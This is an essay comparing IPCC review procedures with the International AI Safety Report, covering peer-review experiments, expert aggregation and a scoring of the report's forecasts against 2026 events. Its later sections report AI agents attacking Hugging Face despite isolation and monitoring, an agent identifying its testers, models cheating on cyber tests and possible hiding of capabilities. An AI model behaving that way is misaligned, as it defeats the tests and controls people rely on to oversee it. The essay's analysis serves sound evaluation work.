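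Governments can oppose a finding without getting it removed, as happened with the passage on cumulative emissions in the IPCC's 2013 summary. The finding was that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed "carbon budget". China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to a carbon budget, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's reports. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of opposition and prepared the chapter accordingly. The approved passage was almost twice as long as the draft.

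Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. Its authors made 598 of them before the approval session in response to written comments from governments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the session. Policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes behind these later changes, compared with 6% for the earlier ones, while scientific rigour accounted for 10%, compared with 18%. The researchers concluded that approval adds value, though they acknowledged that failures of consensus can distort a summary.

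This is the most systematic evidence in favour of line-by-line approval, but it has two weaknesses. First, Christopher Field, who co-wrote the study, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary on impacts. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes him calling the approval process "a little jewel". Second, none of the 11 purposes in the classification was protecting a national interest, so a change that a delegation wanted for political reasons would have had to count as something else, such as "balance" or "emphasis". The word counts don't depend on judgement, but a longer passage is not necessarily more accurate.

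So the Berlin cuts made the summary less complete but didn't make the remaining sentences false. A later case may have been worse. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes news reports that countries producing fossil fuels and meat obtained changes that directly contradicted the scientific evidence.

Approving a summary also doesn't commit a government to all the findings. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, then added a statement to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed them all.

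### Proposals for AI

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues suggested that the United Nations and the independent group behind the British-led report could do different parts of an international assessment of AI, since the UN has broader political legitimacy and a smaller group can move faster. Governments have ended up with roughly this arrangement.

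Bommasani, one of the writers of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, draws a different lesson from the IPCC. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He thinks Bengio's team already synthesises evidence well but has too much work to take on consensus too. He argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, should do that instead. It could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

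Bommasani suggests fairly technical topics, including which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether laws should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in a Biden administration executive order. Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

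The surveys are probably the most useful part of the proposal because they would show how many researchers hold each view, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report doesn't. But attending a conference does little to qualify someone to judge questions such as AI's effects on employment, and many attendees work for AI companies. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage these conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. The plan would also leave out governments, whose involvement is the main reason the IPCC's summaries carry political weight.

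Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus could fragment it. Oppenheimer and colleagues had recommended nearly the opposite for climate science. They proposed more short reports on particular risks, perhaps by competing teams. The ice sheets are a good argument for competing teams. If one team had projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise and another up to two metres, governments would have seen at once how uncertain the science was.

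In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify AI risks. They compare estimating the likelihood and harm of particular scenarios with building a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each event depends on the events before it. They call for independent evaluation and for institutions that can keep the models up to date, and they warn of pressure towards low estimates.

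This pressure matters because small reductions in estimates can compound. Suppose a cyberattack has five stages and succeeds only if all of them do. Its probability of success is the product of the five stages' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. If a committee lowers each probability by a fifth to avoid seeming alarmist, the result falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of what it should be.

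### How far the climate evidence applies to AI

Neither the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, nor the UN Panel needs governments to approve its text, so delegates cannot delete three quarters of a section overnight. But a report can omit a risk without government pressure. The IPCC's 2007 report left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level range, and delegates played no part in that decision. The International AI Safety Report could similarly leave out a risk its writers disagree about.

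AI safety reports are also more exposed than climate assessments to an error like the one about the glaciers, because they rely so heavily on sources without peer review. The comparison has limits, since many of these sources are careful research and the writers know the field. Still, allowing such sources is safe only if someone checks them.

Assessments of AI are harder to check than those of climate because companies hold much of the evidence. Glaciologists anywhere could see that the IPCC's 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers was wrong, and researchers could compare its sea-level projections with satellite measurements. If an AI report repeated a developer's mistaken figure for how much its models speed up research, few people outside the company could refute it. Greater openness about procedures, which the InterAcademy Council recommended for the IPCC, would not give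 reviewers access to the company's records.

Not every low figure in an AI assessment is a sign of "least drama", because a late report understates a fast-rising quantity even if its authors are not cautious. The IPCC produces a full assessment roughly every five years. At the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in 2025, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 180-fold in that time (2⁷·⁵).

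Climate scientists also share a physical theory. They could leave out the disputed movement of the ice and still calculate how much seawater expands as it warms. For decades they worked with a common estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's harms from its abilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry's risk methods depend on engineers being able to list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. If an AI panel left out everything its members disputed, it might have little to say about the largest risks.

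Agreement among AI experts is also weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. Hulme cites the philosopher Boaz Miller's three conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the experts come from diverse backgrounds. Bengio's contributors do best on diversity, since they come from many countries and several disciplines. They do worse on shared standards, because a computer scientist, an economist and a security specialist may disagree about whether a staged experiment provides any evidence about the real world.

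The direction of any bias is also uncertain. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough, at least none comparable to the ozone affair. But critics accuse AI researchers both of spreading hype and of ignoring danger, and several of the International AI Safety Report's best-known contributors have staked their reputations on warnings. Some of them might be more embarrassed by having dismissed a risk than by having exaggerated one.

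## Experiments on expert review, group judgement and words for uncertainty

Experimenters can vary one part of a review procedure at a time, although usually on a much smaller scale than an IPCC assessment. The IPCC's history can't show which part of its procedure caused an error, because nobody ran the same assessment twice under different rules.

### What reviewers catch

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested how many mistakes reviewers notice. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers during the study made little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality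 of peer review*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no benefit from training.

The averages may understate how many errors reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. But reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with under 40% of the others.

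Several reviewers together will catch more errors than a single reviewer. On average, each reviewer missed about 71% of the major errors in the first paper. If all errors were equally hard to spot and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers would together find 64% of them (1 − 0.71³) and ten would find 97%. Real reviewers do worse because they tend to miss the same errors.

The problem is easier to see with AI reviewers because a researcher can run the same one again. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or configurations. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Running the same model three times found no new errors, but pooling the results from all the systems raised the total to 93, so a second reviewer was useful only if it differed from the first.

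All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one case Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Omissions are also a serious problem in assessment reports, as the IPCC's treatment of ice flow showed. Reviewers mostly respond to what a draft says, so it would probably help to ask them, before they see it, what the report should cover.

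Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system produced 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper for an editor to sort through. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark with 357 errors planted in 30 preprints, plus clean copies to test for false alarms. Given identical instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected. A system that had to look up the cited works caught by far the most citation errors in the astrophysics papers, but had no clear lead on machine learning papers. Somebody who had looked up the source of the IPCC's 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers would also have had a good chance of catching that mistake.

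### When two committees judge the same papers

Peer reviewers look for errors and also decide which work deserves publication. NeurIPS, an AI research conference, tested the consistency of these decisions in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the second.

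| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers that two committees judged** | 166 | 882 |
| **Papers on which they disagreed** | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| **Disagreement expected from random decisions** | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| **Accepted papers that the other committee rejected** | About half | 50.6% |
| **Rejected papers that the other committee accepted** | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figure for 2021 follows from the acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees that each accepted papers by lottery at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of submissions. The real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had repeated the process.

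Many of these papers were borderline. The 2021 disagreement falls to 16.0% if a narrow rejection and a narrow acceptance count as agreement. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions. A small panel's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that a different panel would have agreed.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, again with only three in common. A team writing an assessment report makes similar choices when it picks a few findings for the executive summary or decides which risks deserve a section, and another team with the same literature might easily choose differently.

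*The present and future of peer review* warns that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. That objection doesn't apply to the 2021 committees, because they didn't know that anyone had duplicated their papers. A better objection is that committees can agree without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references.

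Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked at what happened to the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. The reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Citations are a poor measure of truth, but no better measure was available. They also estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

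Peer review is thus a noisy filter, and a report that cites only reviewed papers isn't necessarily reliable. This partly justifies the International AI Safety Report's use of preprints. According to Bommasani, its writers select sources by originality, impact and how openly they describe their methods, limitations and opposing views. These criteria are sensible, but an original and influential paper can still be wrong.

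### Whether more experts help

The International AI Safety Report lists more than 100 contributors. If each estimated the same quantity, averaging their estimates would cancel out some of their individual mistakes, but fewer would cancel out if the contributors tended to make the same ones.

Suppose *n* experts each make an estimate whose error has variance *s*², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

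*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays the same. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is *s*²(0.3 + 0.7/100), or 0.307*s*². An average of *n* independent experts has a variance of *s*²/*n*, so averaging these 100 experts gives the same variance as averaging about 3.3 independent ones (1/0.307). The table gives the equivalent number of independent experts for other cases.

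| Experts in the group | Worth, if r = 0 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore more accurate on average than a thousand with a correlation of 0.3. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among contributors to an AI assessment. That correlation is unlikely to be close to zero, because most contributors read the same English-language papers, rely on the same few tests of AI models and depend on the same companies for data.

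A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because adding people doesn't reduce it at all. The expected squared error of the average is its variance plus the square of the shared bias. If 100 experts all rely on a developer's figure that is 20 points too high, their average will be about 20 points too high, and so will the average of 10,000 experts who do the same.

Someone choosing authors should therefore prefer people who would be wrong for different reasons over a larger number of similar people. Nationality is an imperfect guide to this, because nominees from 29 countries may all have learned about AI agents from one American study, while an economist and a security engineer from the same city might disagree widely. The formula also assumes that all the experts are equally good. Adding someone for diversity who knows little about the subject could increase the error, even if that person's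 mistakes are independent.

A large group can still be worth having because its contributors cover different subjects. One reviewer who knows about glaciers can correct a passage that a hundred others have accepted. The formula applies best to questions that everybody answers, such as how likely a loss of control is or how fast AI will improve.

### How discussion changes a judgement

Averaging people's estimates works well when their errors are independent and lie symmetrically around the truth, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains. Discussion makes people less independent. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that when people learn what others think, they usually move towards the most common answers. If those answers are wrong, the group can agree on a value far from the truth.

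Suppose the right answer is 50, and four experts privately estimate 20, 30, 40 and 70. Their average is 40. After discussing their estimates, they all settle on 40. The average expert's error has fallen from 20 to 10, but the group's average is still off by 10. A reader sees four experts in agreement and cannot tell that one of them first estimated 70.

*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an experiment in which people in groups of six estimated a proportion, then revised their estimates twice after social interaction. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first revision and to 9.8 after the second. Some of this improvement may simply reflect people moving towards the average.

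Social influence can improve a group's judgement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect depended jointly on how far influence was concentrated in a few people and how the first estimates were distributed. Following the most influential person helps if that person is right when most others are wrong. Bengio's team concentrates influence in the chair and a few lead writers, so their first opinions matter a lot on disputed questions.

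People also drop their private views for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes believing that others know better from feeling uncomfortable about opposing a crowd. A little-known government nominee who disagrees with a Turing Award winner could easily have both reasons.

Discussion ought to help most when each person knows something the others don't. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Each person alone has two reasons to convict and one to acquit. If they share everything they know, they have two reasons to convict and three to acquit, so they should acquit.

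Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, and groups are bad at finding it. They are more likely to mention and repeat what everybody already knows, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 studies, summarised in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked for longer, but mostly spent more of their discussion on shared information.

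Hidden profiles are common in AI assessments. An engineer at one company may know why a safety test failed, and a nominee from one country may know of a harm that no English-language paper describes. Written comments help because reviewers can make a point without interrupting a meeting. But if whoever sorts the comments prioritises points that many reviewers raise, the process recreates the bias toward shared information, and a comment that only one person made may be overlooked even though it may be the most informative.

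### Delphi and the shared draft

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts exchange information with less social pressure. Experts give their estimates and reasons privately. An organiser circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. The organiser then reports the middle estimate and the remaining spread.

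Delphi has done fairly well in experiments. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than an average of separate estimates, two in which they did worse and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and Delphi can't remove a bias that all the experts share.

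Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report start from a draft's wording instead of their own estimates. If the draft describes a risk as "modest", a reviewer who would have said "high" may ask for a small change or let it pass. The secretariat presumably knows who made each comment, so comments from someone famous or a powerful government can carry more weight. Readers see only the final sentence and can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

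Reviewing a shared draft lets experts correct definitions, explain mechanisms and point out missing studies, which is hard to do on a form that collects only numbers. Naming the contributors also makes it possible to spot conflicts of interest. The writers could combine the two methods by asking all contributors a dozen central questions before anyone sees a draft, then publishing the spread of answers next to the text. Doing this for the 2026 edition would also have shown how many contributors thought a loss of control was likely.

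It is hard to know how large these effects would be in a real assessment. Participants in laboratory experiments typically spend minutes or hours on a task with a known answer, whereas nobody knows the correct probability of a catastrophe. The report's writers also have months to look up studies, question developers and reconsider arguments, which should make it easier to uncover information that only one person holds. But they work in the same small field and may need one another's goodwill for years, which could make social pressure stronger than it is among participants who may never meet again.

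An experiment like the one at NeurIPS would be more informative than further laboratory work. A report's organisers could have two teams write the same section separately from the same evidence, then compare the results. Testing one section would be enough to show how much its content depends on who writes it.

### How readers understand "likely"

Even if experts agree on a probability, readers may take away a different one. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities sentences from the IPCC's 2007 assessment conveyed. The assessment used a fixed scale of probability words, and readers interpreted these words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean less than the scale's minimum of 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean more than its maximum of 10%. Their answers also varied with their politics and their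 beliefs about climate change.

Budescu's team repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. Readers again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended. This effect was weaker when the sentence itself included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and readers also distinguished better between the terms. A table of definitions elsewhere in a report is less useful, because readers have to remember it or look it up.

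Most of the participants were lay readers, and officials who work with such reports every day may do better. If officials make the same mistake, they will have too little confidence in the best-established findings about AI risks and will overestimate the probability of remote catastrophes.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no fixed scale for words such as "likely", and its glossary doesn't define that word. Bengio and colleagues use it both for forecasts, such as that AI will automate many cognitive tasks, and for estimates of present facts, such as how much computing power developers have used to train the largest models. They call four scenarios for 2030 "plausible" without ranking them. The scenarios range from no further progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The numerical probabilities they give generally come from outside forecasters.

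Adopting the IPCC's scale would make words for uncertainty clearer, but it wouldn't help much when experts disagree widely. If five experts put a risk at 2% and five put it at 40%, their average is 21%, which none of them believes. A range of 2% to 40% would represent their views better, but it would hide that nobody's estimate is in the middle. Readers would learn most from seeing both groups' estimates and reasons.

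A single probability also doesn't show how good the evidence is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, and recommends communicating confidence in them with words, numbers and graphics together. Its proposed diagram has separate entries for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. For loss of control, such a diagram would let Bengio's team show that experts disagree and that most of the evidence comes from staged experiments, without first agreeing on one number.

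## How the reports' statements compare with later events

The most direct way to test an assessment is to compare its statements with later events. The International AI Safety Report has been coming out for barely long enough to try this. By December 2026, nearly two years had passed since the first full edition and ten months since the second.

The 12 statements in the table meet three conditions:

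- They come from one of the two full editions or the two Key Updates (the short publications in between), or from an article in which the chair and lead writers presented one.
- They describe or forecast something at a known date, so that later evidence could bear on them.
- The writers put them somewhere prominent, such as a summary, a table or a section of forecasts.

"Too slow" means that AI got there sooner than the statement implied.

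| Statement | Confidence | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2025:** OpenAI's o3 results suggest that progress will stay fast or speed up | "May" | Coding tasks that agents complete half the time went from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in roughly a year | Right direction |
| **January 2025 and February 2026:** systems of the day cannot cause a loss of control | Firm; "experts agree" in 2025 | AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but people stopped them | Held up, on the report's definition |
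| **October 2025:** capabilities will probably keep improving, not level off | "More likely" | They kept improving | Held up |
| **November 2025:** tests by three developers could not rule out that new models might help create biological weapons | None | No event could contradict this | Unscorable |
| **February 2026:** agents reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks | Firm; "reliably" means 80% of the time | Three hours by April | Accurate, but soon out of date |
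| **February 2026:** tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 | Only if the trend continues | Three hours by April 2026 | Too slow on hours; days not yet due |
| **February 2026:** AI scores 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| **February 2026:** six years of AI progress happen in two | 20% (AI forecasters), 8% (superforecasters) | One leading company roughly doubled its pace | Undecided |
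| **February 2026:** progress to 2030 could stall, slow, continue or accelerate | All "plausible" | Fast progress so far | Too broad to score |
| **February 2026:** AI cannot solve maths problems that need novel insight | "Most experts agree" | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November | Out of date in nine months |
| **February 2026:** models increasingly tell tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities | "More common"; "could" | An agent identified the institute testing it, and models cheated in tests | Partly right |
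| **February 2026:** risk management will fail to prevent some incidents | "Likely" | Isolation and monitoring failed in the July attack | Held up, but an easy call |

### The late note on o3

Writing ended on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024. OpenAI presented its first results for o3 about two weeks later, and Bengio added a note under his own name before the report came out on 29 January. He wrote that o3 had done much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including one that he and many other experts had thought out of reach. He concluded that progress might remain fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the chapters were finished.

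He was right about the direction. According to an article he and the lead writers published in Transformer that October, the best systems could complete software tasks about 40 minutes long half the time in January 2025, and tasks over two hours long at the same rate in August. But the word "may" in his note would also have been compatible with a slowdown, so he deserves only modest credit for the forecast.

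It deserves more credit as a correction, because without it the report would have been out of date on its main subject when it was published.

### Half an hour, and then several days

The 2026 edition's figures for coding tasks come from METR, which explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. These lengths measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can work by itself.

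Bengio and colleagues based their statement that agents could "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks on an 80% success rate. They conceded that this rate was probably too low for many professional uses.

Several sources cover events after the reports. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher, covers Claude Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) covers Opus 4.6, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* covers Claude Mythos Preview. The 80% figures for spring 2026 come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam). Unlike these, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers the company's own research work, not METR's tasks.

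| Date | What the agents worked on | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR's tasks (GPT-5) | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| December 2025 | METR's tasks (Opus 4.5) | About 5 hours | – |
| February 2026 | METR's tasks (Opus 4.6) | About 12 hours | – |
| Spring 2026 | METR's tasks (Mythos Preview) | About 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours |
| October 2026 | Real research tasks at OpenAI | Close: 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | About 16 minutes, by Naam's estimate |

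On METR's tasks, the half-hour figure was about six times too low within three months of publication. These measurements are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for uncertain task times might lower the 50% figures for the best models by about 30% and raise the 80% figures by about 20%, which is too little to explain a sixfold change.

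METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using that spring. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

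The projection for later years assumed that the length of tasks agents can complete would keep doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from half an hour in November 2025 to three hours in about May 2027, but agents reached three hours a year before that date. The projection also gives six hours at the end of 2027 and about nine working days in January 2030.

Naam estimates that in real work, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A minister who took the half-hour figure as a description of ordinary office work would have overestimated what agents could do even in October 2026.

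Part of this gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each task, whereas a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also messier. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are all automatically scorable, never involve other agents and seldom penalize mistakes. His conclusion that the results show almost nothing of substance goes too far, because OpenAI's success rate on its own two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. This suggests that agents are improving at real work too, though from a much lower base.

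Bengio and colleagues had warned that METR's tasks lack the "messy" features of real software work and may overstate progress, and they called the wider problem the "evaluation gap". Later evidence supports their warning better than it supports the number they qualified. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

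The projection for 2030 may therefore be about right for real work, even though it underestimated progress on benchmarks. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to three working days in January 2030 would take about 6.5 doublings in 39 months, or one every six months.

### Forecasts from outside the team

Bengio and colleagues took most of their forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events).

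The Institute's experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Results should beat an even-odds forecast half the time, so one such result proves little. But AI passed the 2030 figure by a wide margin in 2026. Todd puts the best score at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The forecast already looked low when Bengio's team published it, because AI needed only another 15 points to reach the 2027 figure.

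The statement that AI could not solve mathematics problems requiring novel insight also became outdated. thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The writers were describing the systems of 2025, so they did not make a false prediction, but they did not tell policymakers that this limit might disappear within the year.

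The Institute's forecast about research speed is still unresolved. The Institute asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. Threefold is at the top of that range, and METR studied only one company.

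METR also used a different baseline, comparing October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already faster than in earlier years. A doubling of that pace could amount to a tripling or more compared with 2018 to 2024. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports objections that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

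The OECD's four scenarios are harder to compare with later events because nearly any outcome fits one of them. In the first, AI stops improving after 2025, much as airliners stopped getting faster after 1960. In the third, AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month, and in the fourth they match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. Events in 2026 are strong evidence against the first scenario, but the scenarios describe 2030, and progress could still stall.

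### Risks and safeguards

The statements about risk proved more accurate, partly because they were more cautious. By December 2026, no AI system had escaped human control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use. The attack on Hugging Face came closest. An official who had read that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control might well have been surprised that agents could organise an attack that their developer did not notice for a week.

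The warning about tests correctly identified a growing problem. AISI saw this in 2026 in the agent that identified its testers and in the cheating on AISI's cyber tests. However, Bengio and colleagues worried mainly that models would hide their capabilities, whereas cheating usually makes a model look more capable. It remains unknown whether a model that passed its tests was concealing something dangerous, and successful concealment would leave no record by which to judge the warning.

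The statements about misuse are the least testable. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, and that manipulation "may increase" as capabilities improve. No later event could show either statement to be wrong. Later events also couldn't disprove the second Key Update's statement that developers could not rule out that their models might help with biological weapons. That statement explains why the companies added safeguards, but it doesn't estimate how likely such help was.

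These sentences may still have been the most honest ones available, because a writer who doesn't know whether attackers will win should say so. But a minister can't tell from "uncertain" whether the odds are even or nine to one, and nobody can later hold the writers to a forecast that vague.

### How other forecasters did

Todd scored 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

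| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Task length at 80% success, on METR's tasks | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% a year earlier |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% a year earlier |
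| AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on both tests than most forecasters did, but progress was faster than even he expected. The mathematics survey dates from December 2024, when Bengio's team was finishing the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, so the researchers whose papers the report summarised also underestimated progress.

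Todd chose which forecasts to score and included his own, though he judges himself harshly. He had given only a 7% chance of a mathematical breakthrough of this kind by the end of 2027 before it happened. His results also depend on what is measured. He rates *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, as one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Naam calculates that the same scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI agents could complete by a factor of more than 100. Both assessments can be right, because revenue and benchmark scores rose much faster than agents' ability to finish real work alone. Todd also found that most forecasters, including him, had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Bengio and colleagues likewise reported no effect on overall employment.

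Forecasters who worked without a committee made the same kind of mistake as the report, and some made bigger ones. A researcher at METR, which produces the data, is a particularly good comparison because they forecast alone, with no governments to satisfy and no delay in publishing. On 14 January 2026 the researcher predicted that the best model would complete 24-hour tasks half the time by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, according to a copy of *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Within weeks METR had measured 12 hours, and the researcher thought the forecast looked much too conservative.

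### Publication lag and the wrong trend

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. Their report came out on 3 February 2026, 64 days after the cut-off, which is quick for a text that over 100 people worked on. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(64/213), or about 1.23, in 64 days. The delay alone would have made the report's figure for task length about a fifth too low by publication.

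Some of the evidence was older than the cut-off. The chapter on current capabilities gives "just over two hours" as the length of task that AI systems complete with 50% success, which matches METR's August 2025 result for GPT-5. By 19 December, METR had added Opus 4.5, at about five hours. METR added GPT-5.2, at about six hours, the day after the report appeared.

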